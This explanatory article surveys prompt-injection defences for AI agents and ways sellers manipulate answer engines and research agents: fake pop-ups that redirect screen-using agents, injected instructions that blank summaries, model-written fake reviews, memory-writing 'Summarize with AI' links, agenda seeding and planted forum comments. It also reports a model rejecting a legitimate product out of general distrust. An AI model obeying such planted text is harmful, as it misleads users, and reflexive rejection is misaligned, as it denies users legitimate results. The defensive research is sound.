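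FIDES labels every piece of data by how far the system can trust it and who may see it, and checks a policy before any consequential action. In their test, attacks on an ordinary agent succeeded 152 times. With policy checks, the researchers counted no successes against FIDES, and none against the ordinary agent either. The checks therefore provided the security, and the labels for hidden text mainly helped the agent to get work done in spite of them. The figures below are the share of tasks completed by agents using OpenAI's GPT-4o, with no attacker present:

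| AgentDojo tasks | Ordinary agent | Ordinary agent with policy checks | FIDES with policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Part of this drop in task completion should shrink as models improve. In the travel tasks, where GPT-4o often mishandled the labels, replacing it with OpenAI's o1 raised completion from 41% to 68%. Another part is deliberate, because many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy forbids. A better model can't complete those tasks unless someone decides that the file is trustworthy.

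*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a range of designs that all trade the ability to do arbitrary tasks for resistance to prompt injection. They therefore suit an agent with a narrow job better than a general assistant. In the plan-then-execute pattern, the agent commits to a list of actions before it reads anything untrusted. CaMeL belongs to the code-then-execute pattern, in which the plan is a program. Another pattern guards against hostile text in the user's own request by removing the request from the model's input before the model writes its reply.

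Agents that operate a computer through its screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before every click. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, had the privileged model write a complete plan without seeing the screen, with branches for whatever might appear there. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 for AgentDojo plans. When a task counted as done if any of five attempts worked, the protected system retained up to 57% of the performance of an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.5. With one attempt, it retained 28%.

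Foerster and colleagues also adapted FIDES for screen use. The adapted version completed about as many tasks as CaMeL within five attempts. However, it calls the planning model at every step and used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, while CaMeL used 1.88 times as many.

Planted text could not add new actions to these plans, but it could influence which branch the agent took. Websites often show cookie pop-ups, so the plans included a step to find and close them. The researchers placed a fake cookie pop-up inside an advertisement, and the model that reads the screen returned the location of the fake pop-up's button. The agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. Checking the screen against the page's code stopped the trick in simple banners but not in more elaborate ones. A second model that reviewed the first one's answers had trouble telling fake pop-ups from real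 ones.

A policy would not easily have caught this either. A policy for sending email can check the recipient, but a click specifies only a position on the screen, and the same click might close a notice or confirm a payment. Foerster and colleagues therefore ran their tests without policies, and say that future systems will have to translate clicks into meaningful actions before policies can govern them.

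Commercial products already use parts of this approach. Claude's web fetch tool, for example, can open only certain addresses. A limit like this is much easier to add than a full set of tags and policies, which someone has to write and maintain for every tool.

### Asking the user

When a policy can't determine whether an action is safe, the system usually asks the user. Reddy and Gujral rate human review of outside content as one of the strongest defences against EchoLeak, effective against five of the six weaknesses they list. They ran no experiments, however, and their rating assumes that the reviewer notices what is wrong. They suggest, for instance, that Copilot could ask permission before fetching an outside address. In EchoLeak the browser contacted a Microsoft address, which most employees would probably have approved.

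People also get used to approving an agent's requests. Willison worries that users who are constantly asked for approval will end up approving everything. He notes that even experts make mistakes when tired, as the security researcher Troy Hunt did when he fell for a phishing email while jet-lagged. Costa and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit this habit of approving requests. An agent that asks about every step may therefore be less safe than one that asks rarely, because its users stop reading the requests.

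Tallam and Miller propose that an agent ask the user only before actions that matter. It could read public or openly shared data without asking. It would request a quick confirmation before using untrusted data to change the user's own files, and a stricter approval before sending email or money. Anthropic's auto mode instead reduces the number of questions by letting classifiers make many of the decisions, so it has the weaknesses of classifiers.

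The content of approval requests matters as well as their number. "Allow this action?" gives a user almost no information for deciding. CaMeL's tags would let an assistant say that it is about to send the budget to an address it found in the shared notes, and that the address isn't in the user's contacts. Bob's colleague could check that in a few seconds. But Willison doubts that ordinary users should have to think about security policies, since he finds them difficult himself after two decades in the field.

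### False statements still get through

These designs limit what an agent does, but they don't ensure that the text it reads is true. In an example from Costa and colleagues, a user asks an agent to summarise three emails and send the summary to a colleague. One email contains an instruction to leave the summary empty. FIDES keeps this instruction away from the planning model, so the agent sends the message to the right person, but the message is blank. A stricter policy could refuse to send any text derived from untrusted email, but then the agent couldn't send such a summary at all. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes the same problem with an agent that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. A planted calendar entry can't redirect the email, but it can change its contents.

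Benchmark scores can leave out attacks that mislead people without taking control of the agent. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successful attacks on FIDES with policy checks, and 14 on a stricter version that never lets a model read the hidden text. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and discounted them all. In some, the attack had only changed the wording of a text, without altering the agent's actions or leaking anything private. Leaving those out is reasonable when measuring whether an attacker took control of an agent, but a person who relied on the altered text would still have been misled. Similarly, Meta says its rule does not address misinformation in an agent's answers.

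A person who reads the agent's output may carry out an injected instruction that the agent was blocked from following. Tallam and Miller describe a document containing an instruction, made to look like a system message, to forward the file to an outside address. CaMeL would stop the agent from following it, but if the instruction appears in the agent's summary, an employee might take it for a genuine request and forward the file by hand. Tallam and Miller recommend also checking everything the agent writes. But such a check depends on interpreting language, so an adaptive attacker can try to word the text to get past it.

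A well-built system of this kind would block only some of the options open to the seller of the Brackwell 20, the invented dehumidifier. His hidden line could not make an agent place an order that the user had not planned or send him the buyer's address. But the quarantined model would still repeat the page's claim that an institute had tested the machine. CaMeL would correctly tag this claim as coming from the seller's page, and an assistant that displayed the tag would give the user a reason to doubt it. But the tag records where the agent found the claim, so if the seller had also built a website for the institute, the tag might name that site instead.

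A false claim can even trigger an action without any planted instruction. Suppose the user tells the agent to buy the Brackwell if an independent institute has tested it. The purchase is then part of the plan, and the policy may allow it because the user requested it. The invented report makes the condition appear true, so the agent buys the machine.

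## Pages optimised to be recommended by answer engines

Like the Brackwell's invented test report, most pages written to be recommended by answer engines contain no instructions to a model. Their writers use generative engine optimisation (GEO), choosing facts, quotations and wording that make a model more likely to use the page.

### How an answer engine chooses

An answer engine makes several choices before the user sees a recommendation, and an author can influence each of them:

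| Stage | What the engine does | What an author can change |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Turns the question into search queries and finds matching pages | The subjects the page covers and the words it uses for them |
| Ranking | Orders the pages and keeps the top few | Signals that ordinary search engines use, such as links from other sites |
| Choice of passages | Gives the model whole pages, summaries or short extracts | Whether the main facts make sense when read alone |
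| Wording | Writes the answer, cites some sources and recommends something | Figures, quotations, tone and claims about rivals |

A page that the engine never retrieves can't affect the answer. *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models* (Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2024) points out that a seller must therefore start with ordinary search engine optimisation (SEO) to get the page into the top results. Search companies recommend some SEO methods, such as descriptive web addresses, and ban others, such as *keyword stuffing* (filling a page with likely search terms).

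*Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026), a critical survey of GEO research, reports that changes meant to influence the model that writes the answer can make a page harder to retrieve.

### The first GEO experiment

*GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) named the practice and tested nine ways of rewriting a page. For each of 1,000 queries, GPT-3.5 used the top five Google results to write an answer with citations. A language model then rewrote one of the five pages, chosen at random, and GPT-3.5 answered again.

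The main measure of visibility was a word count. A page's score is the number of words in the sentences that cite it, divided by the number of words in the answer. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. Sentences count for exponentially less the later they appear, because people are more likely to read the beginning. The scores are then scaled so that the five pages add up to 100%. An unchanged page scored 19.3% on average, close to an equal share of 20%.

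| Change to the page | Score | Relative change |
|---|---|---|
| Add quotations | 27.2% | +41% |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | +31% |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | +28% |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | +27% |
| Add technical terms | 22.7% | +18% |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | +14% |
| Sound more authoritative | 21.3% | +10% |
| Add unusual words | 20.5% | +6% |
| Add search keywords | 17.7% | −8% |

Marketing claims that GEO raises visibility by 40% are based on the top row. In absolute terms, the page's share of the answer rose by about eight percentage points, and the study did not count visits or sales. The survey rejects 40% as a general claim because it is the best result on one measure in one set-up. On a second measure, based on GPT-3.5's ratings of qualities such as relevance and influence, the best gain was 28%. On Perplexity, a commercial answer engine, adding quotations raised the word-count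 score by about a fifth.

Neither measure accounts for whether the added material is true. In one of the paper's examples, the rewriting model added an unsourced claim of "a staggering 70% increase in robotic involvement" to a page about automation, and the page's visibility rose by 65.5%.

The test also began after retrieval and ranking, when the page was already among the five that the model would read. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) notes that testing on a fixed set of pages became the standard way to compare GEO methods. This isolates the effect of the rewriting, but a real seller's page has to get into the set first. *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?* (2026) introduces a benchmark meant to address this by publishing rewritten product pages and observing how answer engines rank them. The survey reports low confidence that any honest GEO method makes a page lastingly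 easier to find across several engines, so the benefit to a company that pays for GEO is uncertain.

When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the score of the page that Google ranked fifth rose 115% on average and the top page's score fell 30%. They see this as a chance for small sites to compete with large ones. But the scores always add up to 100%, so each gain takes from the other pages, whose owners then have a reason to respond by optimising too.

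### Moving a product from last place to first

Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization*, pursued the harder goal of getting a model to recommend the last product on a list first. They chose 200 products in each of 15 Amazon categories and collected the top ten results of an Amazon search for each. They then asked GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 or Grok 3 to rank the ten listings. With unmodified listings, the tenth product never reached the top five, because the models largely kept Amazon's order.

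The researchers model this bias by setting the logarithm of a product's chance of being ranked first equal to *f* − *λk* + *c*, where *f* measures how well the listing's text suits the query, *k* is the product's place in the search results, *λ* is the penalty for each place further down, and *c* is a constant. The tenth product therefore needs an *f* that is 9*λ* higher than the first product's to have the same chance.

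CORE changes the ranking by adding text to the tenth product's listing. In its most successful versions, one language model drafts the text, the target model ranks the ten products again, and an optimiser revises the draft until the ranking is close to the desired one. An attacker needs to see only the model's rankings. With the most effective kind of text, the tenth product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials and first place in 80.3%.

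CORE can write near-gibberish, a reasoned comparison of the products, or text that looks like a customer review. For the home and kitchen category, Jin and colleagues tested all three against simple filters. They also asked 20 people whether they thought someone had manipulated the text. The ranges in the table cover the four models.

| Added text | First place, no filter | Unnatural text removed | Typical phrases removed | Long text removed | Judged manipulated by people |
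|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near-gibberish | 31–35% | 0% | 31–35% | 31–35% | 98.5% |
| Reasoned comparison | 77–82% | 3–4% | 14–19% | 29–33% | 62.1% |
| Customer-style review | 79–84% | 72–78% | 56–61% | 62–68% | 18.4% |

People also suspected 12% of the unmodified listings, so the fake reviews looked almost normal. The phrase filter worked best against them, but its list includes "first", "then" and "step", so it would probably remove many honest reviews too.

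In the paper's sample review, the supposed writer has used an air fryer for six months, calls a rival product overrated and mentions a picky teenager who liked the chicken wings. A language model made up all of these details. The kind of text that best survived the filters was therefore a false testimonial, which is closer to ordinary review fraud than to prompt injection.

A seller doesn't need to know which model a shopper will use. Reviews that CORE tuned on GPT-4o still put the product first in 58–68% of trials on the other three models.

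Jin and colleagues gave stored listings directly to the models, so they did not test whether the text could get past a marketplace's checks or win a place in its search results. The four models are also well behind current ones. The main comparison is with unmodified listings, so it doesn't show how far a longer but accurate description would have moved the product.

### An invented hot-dog champion

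In February 2026 Thomas Germain, a BBC technology journalist, tested the whole process on live products. Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026) reports that he spent 20 minutes writing an article for his personal website that named him the top hot-dog-eating tech journalist. The article cited a championship that doesn't exist and listed rivals, some invented and some real colleagues who had agreed to take part. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the claim, but Claude was not.

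Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory* says the experiment exposes a serious flaw in common AI tools. The experiment does show that some engines will repeat a person's flattering claim about himself as fact. But Germain had chosen an easy target, since probably nobody else had ever ranked tech journalists by hot dogs eaten, and his page had no competition at any stage. A page selling dehumidifiers would compete with pages from shops, magazines and owners' forums.

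Germain's page resembles the "best of" lists that companies commonly publish on their own sites as marketing, with themselves in first place. Such a list suits an answer engine because it is already written as an answer to "which is best?" In a small trade that no magazine reviews, these lists may be most of what the engine can find, which would put it in nearly the same position as it was with the hot dogs.

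Gizmodo reports that Google's answer later became that no prominent tech journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating, and that ChatGPT also seemed to have stopped naming Germain. By then the experiment was famous, so the change doesn't show that either engine would reject a new false claim of the same kind.

### Why sellers manipulate even when all of them lose

Nestaas and colleagues studied what happens when several sellers manipulate the same engine. They published pages for fictitious cameras, some with hidden instructions, and asked Microsoft's Bing Copilot to recommend a camera from their site. Copilot normally recommended both of two comparable cameras. After the researchers added an instruction to one camera's page, Copilot recommended that camera 2.5 times as often as the other. Against real brands such as Nikon, adding an instruction raised a fake camera's recommendation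 rate from 34.0% to 59.4%, slightly above the 57.9% for the real cameras.

The researchers then had Copilot and Perplexity choose among four products and varied how many of the pages carried an attack. An honest seller could gain by attacking too, no matter how many rivals already did. But when all four attacked, each did worse than when none did. Claude 3 Opus, accessed through Perplexity, often refused to recommend any product when several pages carried attacks.

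Economists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Each party does better by cheating, whatever the others do, but when all of them cheat, they end up worse off than if none had. The table gives invented numbers for how often an engine recommends the Brackwell and one rival.

| | Rival is honest | Rival manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| **Brackwell's seller is honest** | Brackwell 50%, rival 50% | Brackwell 20%, rival 70% |
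| **Brackwell's seller manipulates** | Brackwell 70%, rival 20% | Brackwell 30%, rival 30% |

Manipulation raises the Brackwell's recommendation rate from 50% to 70% if the rival is honest, and from 20% to 30% if the rival also manipulates. The rival faces the same choice, so both manipulate and each gets 30%, instead of the 50% each would get if both were honest. The engine's users also lose, because they get no recommendation 40% of the time and a manipulated one the rest of the time.

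However, sellers compete repeatedly, which can make honesty the better strategy. Suppose each seller stays honest until the other cheats, then manipulates in every later round. A seller who cheats gains 20 points once and loses 20 points in each later round. If a seller values each round at *δ* times the one before, cheating brings no net gain when *δ* is at least (70 − 50)/(70 − 30), or 0.5. But this depends on each seller noticing when the other cheats, which hidden text makes difficult.

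*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (2025) analyses a repeated game of this kind and concludes that capping the success rate of attacks does little to reduce the incentive to manipulate. The invented numbers illustrate one possible reason. If a defence halves the effect of manipulation, a lone cheat gets 60% and two cheats get 40% each. The threshold is still (60 − 50)/(60 − 40) = 0.5, because the defence reduces the loss when both cheat as much as it reduces the gain from cheating alone. The paper suggests making manipulation more expensive and rewarding sites for long-term good behaviour.

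In CORE's tests, too, manipulations partly cancelled out, and the original order mattered again when every seller manipulated. Jin and colleagues gave each of the top three products a different kind of added text. The product with the fake review ranked first in 71–75% of trials when it was originally at the top of the list, but in only 27–32% when the product with the reasoned comparison was there instead.

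Sellers can also attack each other. Nestaas and colleagues warn that an engine might ignore one site because it is described as unsafe on another site, and they know of no clear equivalent in ordinary SEO. They also found that some attacks worked without an explicit instruction.

### Clear writing, hidden advertising and deception

Optimisation is acceptable when the page is truthful, including about who wrote it, and a reader can tell that the author has something to sell. *Useful clarity* meets both conditions. *Undisclosed advertising* may be accurate but hides the author's commercial interest. *Deception* makes false claims about the product or invents a source.

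Suppose the seller of the Brackwell dehumidifier replaces "powerful" on the product page with the litres of water it removes per day at 10°C. Even if the seller only wants to get recommended by an answer engine, the edit is a useful clarification, because the figure helps anyone with a cold cellar and plainly comes from the seller. The edit would be deceptive if the seller had made the figure up.

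Suppose the seller runs a separate site presented as a dehumidifier guide. All its specifications are correct, but it ranks the Brackwell first and doesn't say that the seller owns the site. This is undisclosed advertising. Naming the owner on the page would inform people who visit it, but people who use an answer engine might not see the disclosure, because the engine can repeat the ranking and leave it out.

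CORE's air-fryer review is deceptive even if everything it says about the machine is accurate. The customer does not exist, and an answer engine gives weight to the review because it seems to come from someone with no stake in the sale.

Vague praise such as "the industry standard" is harder to classify. It is too imprecise to prove false, and most people recognise it as sales talk on a seller's own page, but an answer engine may repeat it without naming the seller.

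### Detecting optimised pages

*GEO-Flag* (Chu, Leng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether software can detect optimised pages. Its benchmark, GEOFlagBench, has 3,200 texts on health, finance, technology and travel. Eight GEO methods, including human editing, produced 2,000 of them. The other 1,200 are pages from before October 2022, model-polished versions of those pages, and articles that a model wrote with no GEO aim.

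The best existing detector, a simple classifier based on word frequencies, had an F1 score of 0.880. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses optimised pages or flags ordinary ones. Flagging every page would score 0.770, so 0.880 is less impressive than it looks. Some detectors also seemed to recognise AI writing more than optimisation. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 caught 99% of the pages from the most explicit method but only 4% and 7%, respectively, of the pages that people had optimised.

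Chu and colleagues therefore trained a detector on pairs of texts. It had to score an optimised version higher than the original, but give about the same score to a version in which a model had only polished the grammar and phrasing. This training raised F1 from 0.862 to 0.944 for the model they used.

The detector flagged 8.9% of 10,095 pages that Google Search or Gemini had returned for 1,000 real queries. The rate was slightly higher for Gemini's sources (9.1%) than for Google's results (8.1%). The detector flagged none of the 613 Wikipedia pages but 11 of the 54 Amazon pages. Among pages that gave a modification date, the share flagged rose from 7.0% for 2024 to 16.4% for 2026.

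False alarms may account for part of that rise. The detector's benchmark scores imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of unoptimised AI-written articles, but about 1% of ordinary texts that began with a human author. As more of the web is AI-written, the detector will flag more pages even if GEO stays constant. At those error rates, though, false alarms alone could not produce 16.4%. The rise should also be treated with caution because only a fifth of the pages had a usable date.

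Many flagged pages also cite weak sources. Chu and colleagues rated 69% of the citations on them low for *verifiability*, mostly because the cited site has little editorial control or lets the public add text. This matters because adding citations is a GEO method, and an author can publish a claim on one site and cite it from another. A low rating doesn't mean the cited claim is false.

The detector detects signs of optimisation but doesn't distinguish clear writing from deception, so it could flag the seller's honest figure for litres per day and miss a short lie in plain prose. An answer engine that demoted every flagged page would demote some pages for being clearly written. The flag makes more sense as a reason to check a page's claims against other sources.

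### Buttons that write to an assistant's memory

Some companies have gone from optimising pages to giving instructions to the user's assistant. Microsoft (2026) reported in February that "Summarize with AI" buttons on some websites carry hidden requests. Each button is a link that opens the visitor's AI assistant with a message already filled in. The message contains the summary request the visitor expects, but also an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source or to recommend it first.

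Many assistants keep a *memory*, notes about the user that they consult in later conversations. If the request works, the assistant saves the company's line alongside notes such as the user's job or diet. Weeks later the user might ask for a good accountant, and the assistant would favour the company without retrieving its page or showing any sign of the old instruction. The Decoder's *Some "Summarize with AI" buttons are secretly injecting ads* says the resulting bias can be permanent.

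Using a link to fill in a user's message with a company's words is prompt injection. It gets around the defences that depend on where text comes from, including CaMeL, because the words arrive as the user's own message. A developer could protect the assistant's memory by asking the user to confirm before saving anything from a message that a link filled in.

Microsoft found more than 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies in 14 industries, and noted that free tools make them easy to produce. The prompts came from identifiable businesses promoting themselves. These are counts of attempts, so they don't show how often an assistant saved the instruction or changed a recommendation because of it.

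### What companies and regulators have done

Microsoft has added protections to its Copilot assistant, including prompt filters and memory controls, according to Swipe Insight's *Microsoft blocks AI recommendation poisoning attacks targeting Copilot assistant* (2026). Users can also look through their assistant's stored memories and delete any they don't recognise. Nestaas and colleagues reported the camera attacks to Microsoft in March 2024, and Microsoft acknowledged them and said it was building further protection.

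Platforms have mixed motives because they want sellers to write pages their models can use. Chu and colleagues note that Amazon tells sellers they can write better listings if they understand how its AI shopping assistant interprets product information. This is reasonable advice, but dishonest sellers can use it too.

Consumer law already covers some of the worst cases, whether the reader is a person or a model. In the US, a 2024 Federal Trade Commission rule bans fake customer reviews, which would include CORE's air-fryer owner if a seller published the text. It also bans companies from presenting review sites they control as independent, as the Brackwell's seller does with the dehumidifier guide. But the rule applies to the seller, and someone first has to find out who owns the site. An answer engine that repeats the guide's ranking as neutral advice makes this less likely, because its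 users may never visit the page.

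## One planted comment in a research agent's report

A seller whose own page ranks badly can comment on someone else's page that already ranks well. A popular forum thread about damp cellars may have gained links and readers over many years, and anyone with an account can praise the Brackwell in a reply. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) tests how many AI-written reports one such comment could influence.

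They studied *research agents*, which split a question into parts, run many web searches and write a long report with citations. OpenAI and Google both offer one under the name Deep Research. On many topics, an agent's different searches keep returning the same few public threads. This may make the agent easier to manipulate than it seems, even though it consults many sources and an outsider can't predict its searches.

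### Many searches, the same few pages

The researchers, who work at Cornell Tech, put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source agents called STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Most of the questions were rephrasings of one another, such as different ways to ask for the best antivirus software. The researchers recorded every page that each agent retrieved and calculated the page's *recurrence*, the share of questions on a topic for which the agent retrieved it. For a page *u* and a set *Q* of *n* related questions,

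ρ(*u*; *Q*) = (number of questions in *Q* for which the agent retrieves *u*) / *n*.

OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for all 11 questions comparing two vacuum cleaners, so that page had a recurrence of 1. The agents read only the text on video pages, such as the title, the description and any comments.

For each agent, at least 10 of the 11 topics had a user-generated page that came up for two or more questions. The topic of cancelling an Xfinity internet contract had the most, with 48 such pages in STORM's searches. Weight-loss supplements had at most one, probably because health authorities' websites dominate those results.

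User-generated content made up 16.7% of the pages that Co-STORM retrieved, 18.7% of STORM's and 23.4% of OmniThink's. More than half of it came from Reddit, where volunteers moderate most of the thousands of forums, called subreddits. These shares are probably too low, because the researchers counted only content from eight large platforms. The count excluded Xfinity's customer forum, for example, which some of the study's sample reports list as a source.

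OpenAI's and Google's agents don't reveal which pages they retrieve, so Zhang and colleagues could count only citations. Of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, 623 (12.1%) were to user-generated pages, compared with 3 of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 (0.4%). Gemini also cited 102 of these pages for more than one question on the same topic, so a comment on one of them could reach many users. OpenAI's agent may rarely retrieve forums, or it may read them and cite other sources. In the second case, it could still be manipulated, because an agent can repeat a claim without citing the page it came from.

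### A restaurant that does not exist

Zhang and colleagues built GEOSTORM, a program that sits between an agent and its search service, so that they wouldn't have to post false recommendations on real forums, which would have misled people. GEOSTORM adds the planted text to the end of what the agent receives, but only when a search returns the target page. The live page stays the same.

The target for each agent and topic was the user-generated page the agent had retrieved most often in earlier, unmodified runs. A language model wrote a passage promoting an invented product or business, revised it to make citation more likely, and shortened it to about 13 words.

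One test used a question about the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, Texas. The researchers added a sentence recommending a fictitious restaurant, Sol Azteca, to the text of a thread from Austin's food subreddit. Co-STORM's report listed Sol Azteca alongside real restaurants, called it "highly recommended" and cited the thread.

The planted sentence contained no instruction to the model. The citation was accurate, because the text the agent received from the thread included the recommendation. The agent's mistake was to present one anonymous comment as a general reputation.

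### How often the planted name reached the report

An agent can name the invented business only if it has received the planted text, which the study calls *exposure*. The share of reports that mention the name is therefore

Pr[mention] = Pr[exposure] × Pr[mention given exposure].

For Co-STORM, this is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307. The table's last column shows the result when the researchers added the text to three pages.

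| Agent | Exposure | Mention given exposure | Mention in all reports | Mention in all reports, three pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 40.9% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% | 45.8% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% | 32.8% |

According to the paper's abstract, 38–51% of reports cite the planted text. In the detailed results, those figures are the share of reports that mention the name when the agent was exposed to the text. Across all reports, 22–37% mentioned the name, which is still a large effect for 13 words on one page.

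The agents differ partly because of how they select material. Co-STORM adds every search result to its notes, so it cited the planted text in every run where it received that text. OmniThink keeps only the three passages most similar to the section it is writing, and the planted text was not always among them.

The result also depended on the topic. When STORM received the planted text, it always named an invented roadside-assistance company but never an invented cryptocurrency. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models are less likely to accept claims about unknown currencies, but they did not test this.

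These exposure rates are probably too high for a real comment. Reddit blocks the simple requests that the three agents use to open pages, so they saw only the search engine's excerpt of about 25 words. GEOSTORM always added the planted text to that excerpt. A real search engine takes its excerpt from a thread of perhaps a thousand words, and could easily leave out a new comment.

A second test avoided this problem by giving the agents whole threads from a Reddit archive. The researchers added about 130 words to the end of up to three threads. This text made up 0.5–3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The name then appeared in 18.8% of Co-STORM's reports, 30.7% of STORM's and 18.3% of OmniThink's. Agents exposed to the added text mentioned the name 9 to 12 percentage points less often than in the three-page test with excerpts. Surrounding the text with real discussion therefore weakened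 the attack but did not stop it. The end of a thread is also a bad position, and an attacker could use fake votes to move a comment higher.

The researchers then tried a more dangerous subject, using 460 questions adapted from Reddit posts by people deciding whether to take various substances, most of them not approved by the US drug regulator. The planted text promoted a compound that does not exist. Co-STORM received the text in 99 runs and named the compound in 46 of those reports. That was 10% of all reports, and 46.5% of those where it had received the text, which is close to its rate in the main test. The overall rate was lower than in the main test mainly because these questions were more varied, so the planted text reached the agent less often.

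The study counts a mention whenever the compound's name appears, so some of the 46 reports may not have recommended it. In the sample report, the compound appears as something that dissatisfied users had switched to. Such a mention could be enough for a seller, who could put the name on any product and wait for people to search for it.

### Filtering text and comparing reports

Zhang and colleagues tested a common filter based on *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. If the model gives each of a text's *N* tokens a probability *p*ᵢ based on the tokens before it, the perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*ᵢ). The filter discards the text with the highest perplexity, which removes near-gibberish.

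The planted comments had lower perplexity than the genuine ones because a language model had written them in smooth prose, while real users make typing errors and change the subject. The usual filter, which removes high-perplexity text, would therefore discard genuine comments and keep the planted ones.

Reversing the filter to flag smooth text would not help much. The researchers used perplexity and two related measures to compare 300 excerpts containing planted text with 300 clean ones. They scored each measure by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random planted excerpt as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best reversed measure reached 0.675. A filter that weak would also remove many comments by people who write well.

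A language model could instead judge each excerpt before the agent uses it. The researchers estimated that screening only user-generated pages would add 7–11% to the number of model calls, while screening every page would add 33–61%. They did not measure how many planted comments such a model would catch.

They also checked whether manipulation makes the finished report look unusual. On a similarity scale where identical texts score 1, manipulated reports scored 0.86–0.89 against clean reports on the same question. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored 0.72–0.80 against each other. This shows that the attack leaves most of the report unchanged, but the comparison is a poor test of detection because two reports on the same question should be more alike than reports on different questions. A better baseline would be two clean reports on the same question.

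### Whether blocking forums makes reports worse

An agent that ignores all user-generated platforms can't repeat a comment planted on one of them. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Co-STORM and concluded that it stops the attack but makes reports worse, though their measurements barely support the second claim. A language model graded the reports on qualities such as coverage and depth, and the average score was 4.30 out of 5 with the platforms and 4.26 without. A measure of source variety fell from 0.604 to 0.585.

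The researchers reply that these measures mostly reflect how well the model writes and may miss the loss of first-hand experience. This is plausible, since someone who wants to cancel an internet contract may learn more from customers who have tried than from the company's help page. But if the measures miss this loss, the experiment doesn't show how large it is. Until someone measures it, developers have little reason to reject blocking outright, especially for medical questions, where bad advice can do serious harm.

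Blocking also has gaps, because a list of eight platforms leaves out thousands of smaller forums and any ordinary website that an attacker has broken into.

### Tests on newer models

GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, wrote all the reports in the Cornell attack tests. The researchers did not attack OpenAI's or Google's agents, because that would have meant posting the false text publicly. The results therefore show a weakness in how research agents choose sources, but not how often a current product would repeat a planted comment.

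In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested 13 newer models. They replaced up to three of an agent's top search results with planted material promoting a product or service, and counted a success only if the agent's answer recommended that product or service. The success rate was 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash, 25.8% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 0.8% for GPT-5.4-mini and zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The choice of model therefore matters a lot, although Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all since released newer ones.

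The number of apparent sources also mattered. On average, one page that appeared to come from a respected institution succeeded 14.2% of the time. Three pages of different kinds succeeded 24.8% of the time when they seemed to agree independently, and 37.2% when they cited one another. Repeating the same source did not help. A seller would therefore gain more from a forum comment, a review and a website that support each other than from three copies of one comment. These tests assumed that the agent would find the planted pages, which belonged to the attacker, so the results don't directly show how well a comment in a real thread would do.

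Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect score may partly reflect a general tendency to reject anything unfamiliar. In a side test about software add-ons for agents, it rejected OpenClaw, a real agent program, in 8 of 10 cases that had no planted content. This tendency makes an agent hard to manipulate, but it also leads the agent to reject legitimate new products.

More searching does not reliably correct the problem. *SafeSearch* (2025) describes tests that inserted one unreliable website at different rounds of an agent's search. The attack did not depend on a particular round, even though early insertion gave the agent later rounds to notice the problem.

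Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Security of Deep Research Agents*, reviewed 34 studies and found none that had tested poisoning from start to finish on a commercial product. In their own 3,520 simulated runs, ordinary GEO and prompt injection had almost no effect, but a method they call *agenda seeding* made the attacker's product the top choice in 16–28% of reports. The attacker invents a measure of quality and gets the agent to use it when comparing products. The Brackwell's seller, for instance, could write about a "cellar recovery score" as if every buyer checked it. An agent that adopted the score would search for it and find only pages where the Brackwell does well.

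These results conflict less with the Cornell study than they seem to, because Zhang and colleagues counted any appearance of the name, and an agent will more readily add a product to a list than put it first. Luo and colleagues also tried labelling information by its source, which weakened the attack without making the reports worse. An attacker could get around the labels by spreading the invented measure across several sites.

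### What forum moderators have done

The Cornell simulation assumes that the comment stays online. On a real forum, a moderator who recognised it as planted might delete it before an agent reads it. Zhang told 404 Media for its article *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* that the text alone gives moderators little evidence that a comment is planted, because real people recommend restaurants too.

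Some communities have therefore restricted whole subjects. PPC Land's *Peptide brands are gaming Reddit to steer ChatGPT and Google answers* (2026) reports that in late May 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a subreddit about supplements and experimental drugs, banned new standalone posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They said companies were using the forum to influence AI answers. Members can still discuss these subjects in weekly threads, according to Tech Newsday's *Reddit moderators say companies are using fake posts to influence AI search* (2026). This gives moderators fewer places to watch, but members with honest questions can no longer start their own discussions of these subjects.

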